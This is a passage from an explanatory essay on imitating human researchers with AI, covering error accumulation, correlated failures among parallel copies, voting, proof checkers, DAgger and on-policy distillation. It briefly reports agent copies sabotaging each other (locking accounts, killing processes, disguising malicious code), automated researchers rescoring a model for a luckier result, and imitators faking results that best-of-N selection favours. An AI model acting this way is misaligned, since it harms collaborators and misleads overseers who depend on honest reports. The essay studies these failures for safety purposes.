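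Cohen and Hutter discuss a related scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator starts to treat its own past text as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story. They think this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up deliberately. They add that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of the author's story wouldn't contain a working plan.

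That reply covers AI characters invented by people. It answers Wentworth less well, who has in mind a prediction of what a real superhuman AI would write. Still, a model can write with superhuman skill only if it can work out what a superhuman author would say, and human records contain no examples of such writing. A model of roughly human ability would more likely produce a person's idea of a scheming AI. That could do harm in a system with access to real tools, but people would have a good chance of stopping it.

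### A person under strain

Some bad behaviour on a long run would be accurate imitation. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, suggested in reply to Cohen's proposal to run many fast imitations of people that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so good imitations of them may not be either. Dai argues elsewhere that people's gut instincts developed in a narrow range of situations and can't be trusted far outside it. His example is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. Few people have reliable instincts about whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, or whether saving it first matters.

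Cohen suggests comparing the imitator with the real people when they step in to choose the next action. If they also start to wonder whether they are real, or try to take over the world, the imitator has copied them correctly. He considers these problems minor compared with the usual worries about AI, and doesn't expect well-adjusted people to kill everyone, however strange their circumstances become.

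The distinction affects what engineers should do. Suppose a researcher would have a one in 20 chance of becoming paranoid after two years without human contact, and her imitator does so in five runs out of 20. Better training could bring the imitator's rate down to one in 20 but no further, because a perfect imitator would break down as often as she would. Lowering it further would require better working conditions or imitating a different person. Dai has proposed relying on idealized humans who live with other people in a familiar and supportive virtual environment.

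Drift and strain can also combine. Dai asked how an imitator would answer questions about childhood memories that its training record didn't cover. It would presumably make up something plausible, and it might panic if it later realized that the memories were invented. Inventing them would be an error of imitation, but the researcher might panic too if she made such a discovery. Engineers would find it hard to check whether she would, because her own memories are real and she has never been in that situation.

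## What changes when many copies run in parallel?

Running many copies of an imitated researcher makes it more likely that at least one will do something the real researcher never would. If the copies share a fault, many may fail at once, and a vote among them won't reveal the fault. Choosing the best of many outputs can also turn an imitator's rarest mistakes into its usual results. Even so, teams of up to 10,000 AI agents produced major mathematical results in 2026, with the help of software that can check every step of a proof.

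### A thousand copies for a year

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies for 365 days, and each copy has a one in 100,000 chance per day of a serious departure from what the researcher would do. Over 365,000 days of work, the laboratory should expect 3.65 departures. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^365,000 ≈ 97%.

At the other extreme, every copy fails on the same day or none does. The 1,000 copies then carry the same risk as a single copy, and the chance of any departure during the year is

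1 − (1 − 0.00001)^365 ≈ 0.4%.

If the 1,000 copies can only fail together, the expected number of departures is about the same as if they failed independently, because failures are rarer but each one involves every copy. Real copies would fall somewhere between these two cases. If half the risk comes from causes that affect every copy and half from causes that affect one copy at a time, the chance of at least one departure is about 84 percent, and the chance that all the copies fail together is about 0.2 percent.

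Whether independent or shared failures are worse depends on the harm. If one copy wastes a month on a bad idea, the laboratory can compare its log with the others and repeat the work. If all 1,000 copies pursue the same bad idea, the laboratory has no sound log for comparison and may mistake their agreement for confirmation. But independent failures are worse when a single act does irreversible damage, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, because one copy is enough and the chance that at least one does it is 97 percent.

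When errors are permanent, the amount of work lost at first grows with the square of a run's length, but only in proportion to the number of separate runs. A thousand one-year runs in parallel would therefore waste far less work than a single thousand-year run. This advantage shrinks if the copies read each other's notes, since a misread result in a shared database can mislead all of them.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

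Copies of an imitator have identical weights and differ only in what they have read and in the random sampling of their tokens. An error caused by unlucky sampling usually affects one copy, while an error caused by the weights affects every copy that meets the same situation. If the imitator that read 70.8 percent as better than 71.2 did so because of unlucky sampling, a second copy given the same numbers would probably read them correctly. If it did so because the results table had an unfamiliar layout, most copies would make the same mistake.

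Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning they often act alike where different people would not. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to create something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate. In a third test, agents flooded a shared system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ, but still less than people would.

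The training these models received after learning to predict text may be part of the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from. Changing the sampling temperature did not solve this, and reinforcement learning from human ratings made it worse. A pure imitator that samples from its full probability distribution should vary more.

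Even perfect copies of one researcher would vary only as much as she would if she lived the same year 1,000 times, starting each time with the same education and favorite theories. A field of 1,000 different researchers is much more likely to include someone who doubts an assumption she never questions.

### Voting among copies

Suppose that each copy answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time, and the laboratory takes the majority answer of 101 copies. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least 51 copies are, which has a probability of

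Σₖ C(101, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(101−k) ≈ 10^(−24), with k running from 51 to 101.

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 101. If the copies always give the same answer, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time.

Between these extremes, the benefit of voting depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. A vote among many copies almost always returns the answer that a single copy gives more than half the time. Voting therefore removes most errors on questions that copies usually get right, but makes the wrong answer almost certain on the others. Suppose a copy is wrong 90 percent of the time on one question in 20, and about 6 percent of the time on the rest. Its average error rate is 10 percent. Voting cuts this to 5 percent, and adding more copies won't reduce it further.

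Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. If every pair of copies has errors with correlation ρ, then N copies are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 copies asked how long an experiment will take are worth about ten.

Copies of the same model can agree on a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate computer science course put each question to a model 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers in all. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. For GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at least 80 percent of the answers agreed in 77 percent of the sets of 50. The majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. On 28 percent of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 found it confidently wrong, even though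 they had written their own prompts.

Overall, higher agreement was only weakly associated with higher accuracy. Agreement predicted accuracy better on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the position of an option in the list, so shuffling the options would be an easy way to remove some shared errors. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 percent.

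Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several may not protect a laboratory from shared errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of this agreement probably comes from options that would tempt people too. But errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

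*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

To find out how often a second copy would expose a mistake, engineers need a measure that also counts the cases in which only one copy is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines one:

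correlated wrong answers = (pairs of answers that are both wrong and identical) / (pairs with at least one wrong answer).

Suppose two copies are each wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. Among the questions that at least one copy gets wrong, both are wrong about 5 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and 100 percent of the time if they always err together. When only one copy is wrong, their answers disagree, so a laboratory comparing them would notice a problem.

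Shared errors also make copies less reliable at reviewing each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, each grader overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A copy that reviewed the misread result might approve it for the same reason.

Discussion also doesn't reliably bring out what only one member of a group knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups of Anthropic's Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85 percent of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36 percent. Groups of people have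 the same weakness, so a faithful imitation of a research team would have it too.

Copies can also get in each other's way. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon decided the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage each other by locking accounts, killing competing processes and disguising malicious code as another agent's work. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. Three human colleagues would probably have asked their manager which language to use, and a good imitator of any of them should do the same.

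### Choosing the best of many outputs

Laboratories would often run many copies in order to keep the best result. Suppose that an imitator fakes a result in one attempt out of 10,000, while the researcher would do so once in 100 million. In a batch of 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one fake is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If a faked result looks better than any honest one, the laboratory will pick it, so it will end up with a fake from 63 percent of batches. If the researcher herself made the 10,000 attempts, the figure would be 0.01 percent.

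Training can do little about this, because her records can't show the difference between the two rates. If they contain 1,000 comparable decisions, an act with a probability of one in 10,000 would be absent from about 90 percent of such records. An imitator is therefore least accurate about the things she almost never does, and choosing the best of a large batch means searching among those things.

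In terms of KL divergence, picking the best of N outputs moves the result away from the imitator by at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

nats. For N = 10,000 this is 8.2 nats, or about 0.00008 per token over a year's log of 100,000 tokens. A check on the average difference per token could easily miss it.

Honest mistakes can rank first in the same way. If 10,000 reports describe new training methods whose true improvements vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the best true improvement will be about four points. If one report in 1,000 contains a misreading that adds ten points, the batch will contain about ten such reports. The chance that it contains none is less than one in 20,000, so a report with a misreading will almost certainly rank first.

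Choosing the best output from many parallel copies filters out mistakes that make an output look worse, such as a log that repeats one paragraph for pages. A larger share of the errors left in the winning outputs will therefore look like success. A leaderboard that keeps only the top score creates the same pressure. For example, some of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers rescored an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier result.

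Picking at random from the top tenth of the batch, instead of always taking the best output, would limit the damage. Any act would then be at most ten times as likely as it was for a single copy, so a fake that a single copy produces one time in 10,000 would be selected at most one time in 1,000. However, the laboratory would usually miss the best honest result too.

### Large teams with a proof checker

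This problem is largely absent from mathematics when researchers write proofs for the proof checker Lean. An agent can be wrong thousands of times without harming the result, because the checker rejects the failures. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 750 independent attempts have a more than 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an early large project in which dozens of agents, with direction from a researcher, wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. The Lean version took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after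 moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof.

The company then repeated the work with a larger team and less guidance. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first project and writing a proof one-seventh as long. They started with 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results from the first project. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents shared a database for claiming tasks and exchanging notes, and a grader checked each proof they submitted.

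The Russian-language article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) reports that one agent had put the chance of proving the hardest statement at under 1 percent. Once almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep, and had a proof after 28.4 hours. The work could be divided this way because Lean can check each piece separately, so one helper can build on another's result without trusting the agent that produced it.

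OpenAI used a team ten times as large on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that smooth motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. According to Quanta Magazine, this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

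The company also took steps to stop the agents from all pursuing the same answer. It asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Only one of these statements could be true, so some groups were bound to spend their time on a false one. Later the company used its coding tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. An imitated research team could use the same method, but giving copies opposite assignments changes only their contexts, so they would still share any fault in their weights.

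In the third project, the agents had to improve on the human record. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that wrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean over 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more serious departures that the team had to resolve. A perfect imitator of the original mathematicians would have repeated those errors. Lean accepts any correct proof, whether or not a human would have written it, so the success of these teams is little evidence of how faithfully a model can imitate a person.

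### What a proof checker can miss

Agents that search for anything a checker will accept may find a fault in the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that Lean accepted because of a bug. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Once such a bug is fixed, developers can rerun old proofs, whereas it is much harder to correct a human reviewer's judgment and redo their past reviews.

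A more common problem is a correct proof of the wrong statement. The website Left to Solve invites people to point their AI agents at open mathematical problems and checks the answers in Lean. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that some agents produced valid proofs of questions that had been translated into Lean incorrectly, which the site puts in a separate category. If an error in the statement makes a problem easier than intended, one of the hundreds of agents at work is likely to solve it quickly.

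The written explanation can also differ from the proof the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hansen thinks that the Lean code reflects a solution but that the accompanying paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

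People therefore still have to check that the Lean statement matches the problem they intended. Five physicists did this for an AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists confirmed the Lean statement matched the problem and accepted the result, although they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written argument.

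### Research that nobody can check this way

Software engineering has weaker checks that still work well. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system, a demanding test, but it could still mistranslate other programs. Anthropic's game project had no comparable test. Swarms of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game, and every version was poor, with confusing controls and a pace too fast for people. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and Anthropic attributes the results to the models' poor taste.

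The harder a problem is, the better the check has to be. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the check accepts a wrong one. If the check never rejects a right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right is

s / (s + (1 − s)f).

| Chance that an attempt is right | Check accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Check accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% of accepted answers are right | 69% |
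| 1% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.2% |

Running more copies produces more accepted answers but does not change the share of them that are correct. If one attempt in 10,000 solves a problem, even a reviewer who catches 99.9 percent of wrong answers will approve about ten wrong ones for each right one. If the reviewer is another copy, it may approve a far higher share of the mistakes that copies tend to make.

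Some alignment research can be checked automatically. A computer can verify a theorem about a learning algorithm or confirm that a training method raised a score on a hidden test. But it can't establish that the test measures honesty, or that a method which works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. There is also no automatic check for choosing which question to study, explaining why a model misbehaved or judging a philosophical argument. To prove that an AI system is safe, somebody would first have to define safety as exactly as the statement of a theorem, and nobody has done so.

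Fidelity to the human researcher matters most when readers can't check a conclusion directly, because they might still trust it if a careful researcher would have reached it too. Agreement among 1,000 copies doesn't show that the researcher would have reached the same conclusion, because the copies could all have departed from her in the same way.

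## Does correction by the human stop the build-up?

Correction can stop errors from building up if the human labels enough of the situations the imitator gets into, and if she could repair the mistakes she finds there. Recent experiments on language models mostly support this, but they use a larger model as the corrector, which can score every token with little compute. A human researcher would need longer to label every action in a month-long run than to do the month's work herself. An imitator that requests labels only when its candidate models predict different actions could need far fewer of them, but if none of those models matches her, it can make mistakes without requesting a label.

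### Labels for the imitator's own runs

The standard method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced along with their racing-game experiment. It is a form of on-policy training, which means that the learner's own behaviour produces the situations it trains on. The method has five steps:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and engineers train a first imitator on the record.
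2. The imitator does the task alone, and the engineers save the situations it gets into.
3. For each of these situations, the demonstrator says what she would do next.
4. The engineers add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new imitator on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the imitator that does best in a separate test.

Suppose the imitator's log contains the misread result from day one, and the engineers show the researcher this log and ask what she would write on day two. If she looks back at the scores and writes a correction, the next imitator will have an example of how she corrects this kind of mistake. Her own logs may contain very few such examples.

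In early rounds, engineers can let the demonstrator take some of the actions, because the first imitators make so many mistakes that they reach situations later imitators never will. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the imitator takes every action from the second round on, often works best.

The guarantee comes from comparing runs in which the imitator does the first part and the demonstrator does the rest. If the imitator hands over one step later, only one action changes. Let μ be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. It takes T such changes to get from a run done entirely by the demonstrator to one done entirely by the imitator, so the total added loss is at most μTε, where ε is the imitator's error rate in situations it gets into by itself.

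Behaviour cloning makes no promise about that error rate. In DAgger, an imitator that errs in a new kind of situation adds that situation to the training data for the next round, so the same weakness can't go unnoticed round after round. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the imitators satisfies

J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + μTε_N + a constant,

where J is the expected total cost of a run. ε_N is the lowest average error rate that any single model in the set can achieve over all the situations from N rounds.

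This limit grows only in proportion to T, as long as μ doesn't grow with T. A month's log at 400 tokens per working day has about 8,000 tokens. With ε_N = 0.0001 and μ = 10, the limit is eight lost steps plus the constant, while the quadratic limit for behaviour cloning is 6,400. But if mistakes are permanent, μ grows with T, and DAgger's limit is no better than the quadratic one.

The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT, which is about 80,000 for this log, and assumes unlimited runs in each round. In practice, engineers stop far sooner, so they rely more on experience than on the theorem. However many labels the researcher provides, ε_N stays high if no model in the set can both do her normal work and make the right corrections.

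### A larger model as the corrector

The current version of this idea for language models is on-policy distillation. In the procedure that the AI company Thinking Machines describes in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a student model writes an answer. A stronger teacher model then reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Training penalizes each token x by

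penalty = log q(x | text so far) − log p(x | text so far),

where q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. Averaged over text the student writes, the penalty is D(q‖p), the divergence that engineers can't reduce directly with a human's records. A teacher model can supply the missing probabilities for every token in a single pass.

Thinking Machines illustrates the method with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treats the puzzle as arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the tokens that start the wrong lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from what the student has already written. In a researcher's log, such a teacher might penalize a misreading but none of the entries built on it. The student would then learn to misread less often, but not to notice a misreading a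 week later.

On-policy distillation takes less computation than the alternatives. Thinking Machines started with a model that scored 60 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition after training on 400,000 fixed prompts, and raised its score to 70 percent by on-policy distillation with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimated that reaching 70 percent by training on fixed answers would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The Qwen3 team reported a score of 74.4 percent after 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6 percent after 17,920 processor-hours of reinforcement learning.

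Those scores show that the student solves more problems, but not whether its errors build up less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*. They compressed small language models to fewer than three bits per weight, which slightly disturbs every prediction, then trained each compressed model to match an uncompressed one on fixed text. The models recovered less of their original performance on tasks that required longer answers: 86 percent on questions that required no writing, 27 percent on problems with answers of about 410 tokens, and 16 percent on those with answers of about 3,200 tokens.

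They then added on-policy distillation. The table shows the results for the smallest model, at the milder compression, on a set of mathematics problems.

| Version of the model | Answers that ended in a loop | Answers that ran out of space | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 12% | 27% | 27% |
| Compressed, trained on fixed text | 70% | 95% | 10% |
| Compressed, after on-policy distillation | 17% | 53% | 24% |

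Across four models and two levels of compression, average performance on these problems rose from 35 to 70 percent of the original models' level. The same number of further training steps on fixed text helped much less. This is good evidence that practice on a model's own output reduces the build-up. However, the training also rewarded correct answers, which a pure imitator's training wouldn't, so the teacher's corrections may account for only part of the gain.

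The method also corrects only what the student happens to write. Thinking Machines sampled four answers per prompt, about 300,000 in all. If each answer had a one-in-a-million chance of including a mistake the teacher would never make, the chance of that mistake appearing even once in training would be about 27 percent.

A penalty also gives the student little guidance towards a better action. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that when training lowers the score of a token the teacher rates poorly, it raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's existing probabilities. If the imitator is very unlikely to go back to the raw scores, penalizing its other choices will barely change that. Showing the student what the teacher would have done works better here, and a human can provide that kind of label.

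The larger difficulty in imitating a researcher is that the corrections don't come from the researcher herself. If engineers trained a large model on her logs and used it to correct a smaller one, the smaller model would inherit any drift in the larger one.

### Corrections that come too late

A teacher can give poor advice when the student has started badly. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this by having a teacher finish mathematics answers that a much weaker student had begun. The teacher usually did far better than the student when the student's opening was short. As the opening got longer, the teacher's accuracy quickly fell towards the student's.

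Corrections late in an answer also helped much less than early ones. Training on only the first 30 percent of the tokens in each answer worked about as well as training on all of them, while training on the last 30 percent taught the student almost nothing. By the time the student stopped improving, its divergence from the teacher had fallen by only about 20 percent. Giving more weight to early tokens, as the paper proposes, raised a larger student's score on a 2025 mathematics competition by 6.9 points early in training but by only 1.7 at the end.

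Language models may be especially bad at this kind of correction, since they tend to continue whatever they read, but a human could have a similar problem. On day two, the researcher can find the misread result by looking at one table. By week ten, dozens of entries are based on the claim that the new method works, and she might accept it herself unless she has time to check it.

Several methods therefore go back to a point before the student went wrong. The method in *Backtracking When It Strays* checks whether each step of the student's reasoning is likely enough under the teacher, with a looser limit where several next steps are reasonable. When a step falls below the limit, the software finds the sharpest drop in likelihood up to that point and has the teacher continue from just before it. The training example keeps the student's mistake, followed by a transition and the teacher's better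 continuation, to show the student how to correct itself. The method improved reasoning scores by about 3 percent on average.

In *DTDD* (2026), the teacher scores the student's early tokens as usual but then writes the rest of the answer itself, and the student learns that part by behaviour cloning.

A human could use the backtracking method too. Somebody would have to find the misreading, show the researcher the log as it stood just before that entry, and record what she writes. The engineers could then place her version after the faulty entries as a correction. But finding the misreading takes most of the work, and a teacher model's probabilities may not help. If the model doesn't compare a sentence such as "the new method helps by 0.4 points" with the table, it won't give the sentence an unusually low probability.

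### Experts who take over part way

When an agent works with software or other tools, an expert can take over a run and continue it instead of scoring tokens. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, tested this on agents that fix bugs in code. A student model started each run, and a stronger model, the expert, took over at a random turn among the first 30. The researchers kept the runs in which the final code passed all its tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

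Compared with training on complete expert runs, this raised the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, by a relative 14 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13 percent for one with 32 billion. The best large model fixed 40.0 percent of the bugs. In the same researchers' tests, an earlier model trained on complete runs fixed 36.4 percent, but its developers had measured 40.2 percent. The gain over the earlier model is therefore no larger than the difference between the two measurements of that model.

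The same project provides some of the clearest evidence that agents drift from their experts. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer describes how the team converted partial runs into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then compared the student's runs with the expert's at each turn. The distance grew steadily, at about the same rate for the small and the large student. The distance between groups of the expert's own runs stayed close to zero, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the growth.

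Training on runs that the student had completed alone made the large model worse, even though all of those runs had passed their tests. Some runs included bad habits, such as repeatedly reading the same files, and training reinforced these along with the behavior that led to success. An AI imitation of a researcher could have the same problem if a laboratory retrained it on its own successful projects.

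In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) went back to the original method, in which the teacher labels every turn. The teacher also took some of the actions, less and less often as training went on, so that early runs didn't fail before they reached the later stages of a task. The student model with 4 billion parameters fixed 27.3 percent of the SWE-bench Verified bugs, and the one with 8 billion fixed 29.8 percent. On-policy distillation scored about four points lower at both sizes. The method needs the teacher's choice of action but not its probabilities, so in principle a human could be the teacher.

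Human time is expensive, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines how to use a teacher's time well. When an expert continues to the end of a task, most of the recorded situations result from the expert's own actions, and the student will rarely reach them. But a single step may be too short to show a recovery. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, two or three turns of help gave nearly all the benefit. In a simulated household, five turns worked better than one.

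On command-line tasks, a student trained on three-turn corrections beat the best student trained on complete demonstrations, and the teacher's total cost was 83 percent lower. In the Wikipedia tests, the researchers also had the teacher continue only the runs in which the student had failed. This cut the teacher's cost by a further 30 percent compared with continuing all runs and keeping the successes, with about the same accuracy. However, this method requires knowing which runs failed, which may not be clear after a month of research.

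### How long would a month of labels take?

A teacher model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can provide 400 million probabilities for a month's log of 8,000 tokens, while a researcher can only say what she would write next. To find out whether she would write a certain sentence one time in 100, engineers would have to ask her the same question hundreds of times, and she would have to forget her earlier answers each time.

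She could label actions instead of tokens. In the phone recordings that Shaikh and colleagues collected, people took about 200 actions per hour. At a similar pace, an imitated researcher would take about 32,000 actions on a computer in a month of 160 working hours. Suppose she needs 30 seconds to label an action while reading along, but 15 minutes to understand the log when she starts at a random point.

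| What she does | Time | Actions labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Labels every action in order | 267 hours | 32,000 |
| Labels 320 separate actions | about 83 hours | 320 |
| Takes over at 40 points, for 15 minutes each | 20 hours | about 2,000 |

Labeling everything takes two-thirds longer than the work itself. Ten rounds of DAgger would take about 2,700 hours, or nearly 17 months. Separate labels yield the fewest labels per hour, because the labeler spends almost all her time catching up. Short takeovers yield about 25 times as many. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* describes the same effect in computation, since a teacher model has to process the whole history each time it joins a run.

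Twenty hours a month is a manageable workload, especially as the labels improve every copy of the imitator, but the estimate is optimistic. Fifteen minutes may be enough to read a few days of a log, but not to understand three weeks of somebody else's experiments. She may also be unable to say what she would do next until she has run an experiment herself. And 2,000 labels cover only about 6 percent of the month, so they would probably miss a misreading that happens only once.

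### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The number of labels could fall much further if the imitator asked for them only when it needed them. The cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* works this way. It has only one run and learns while it works, whereas earlier theory assumed that the learner could start again after each run.

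It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a starting weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It multiplies each candidate's starting weight by the probabilities that the candidate gave to all the actions the human has chosen so far. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Actions the imitator chose itself don't count.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps every candidate whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates.
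3. It performs each possible action with the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives, and with the remaining probability, θ, it asks the human to choose.

Suppose that two candidates remain when the imitator reads the log with the misread result.

| Next action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a larger experiment | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Recheck the scores | 30% | 50% | 30% |
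| Start something else | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask the researcher | – | – | 20% |

If candidate B matches her exactly, she would plan a larger experiment 40 percent of the time. The imitator plans one by itself 40 percent of the time, and another 8 percent of the time it asks her and she chooses one, for a total of 48 percent. In general, as long as the true model is among those kept, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if she were in charge. When the candidates agree, θ is zero and the imitator behaves exactly as she would.

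### What the theorems promise

The main results depend on a single number,

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the starting weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that if θ is cubed at every step and added up over an endless run, the expected total is at most s. The imitator may therefore never stop asking completely, but its questions must become rarer and rarer. A similar limit applies to the difference between the imitator's own action probabilities and the human's.

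If the true model stays among those kept and α is far below w, the total divergence from the imitator to the human over t steps is at most about

s^(1/3) · t^(2/3).

If the error per step were constant, doubling the length of a run would double the divergence. Here, doubling the length multiplies the limit on divergence by only about 1.6, so the average divergence per step falls towards zero as runs get longer. The limit also applies to the direction of divergence that gives more protection against inhuman acts.

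The last theorem covers events that would be unlikely with the human in charge. If such an event has probability P in her run, then its probability in the imitator's run, with the true model still among those kept, is at most

t²s / ( log(t²s / 27P) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3P^(1/3))) )³.

For extremely small P, this limit is close to t²s divided by the cube of log(1/P). Squaring the probability, for example from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, doubles the logarithm and so cuts the limit to about an eighth. Because the limit shrinks so slowly as P falls, it is useful for rare acts only if s is small.

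In the paper's example, s is very large. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Four features for each of three clients make 12 probabilities, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidates. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

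With α = 10⁻¹⁴, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem would allow the imitator to ask a question at all 32,768 steps of the example. In 20 simulated runs, it asked about 487 questions on average (1.5 percent of the steps), and no client left. About 12,300 of the steps involve a request, so it handled roughly 96 percent of the requests alone.

The records from one run show how cautious the method is. After 1,000 steps, the best-supported candidate gave one combination of features for the second client a probability of 22 percent. Other candidates still under consideration gave it between 11 and 44 percent. The imitator used the lowest of these figures, so it chose that combination without the human's help with a probability of 11 percent and left the rest to the human.

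The example is encouraging because it suggests the theorem is loose, but it is also a very easy case. Only three kinds of request come up, each thousands of times, and the human's preferences never change.

### When no candidate is right

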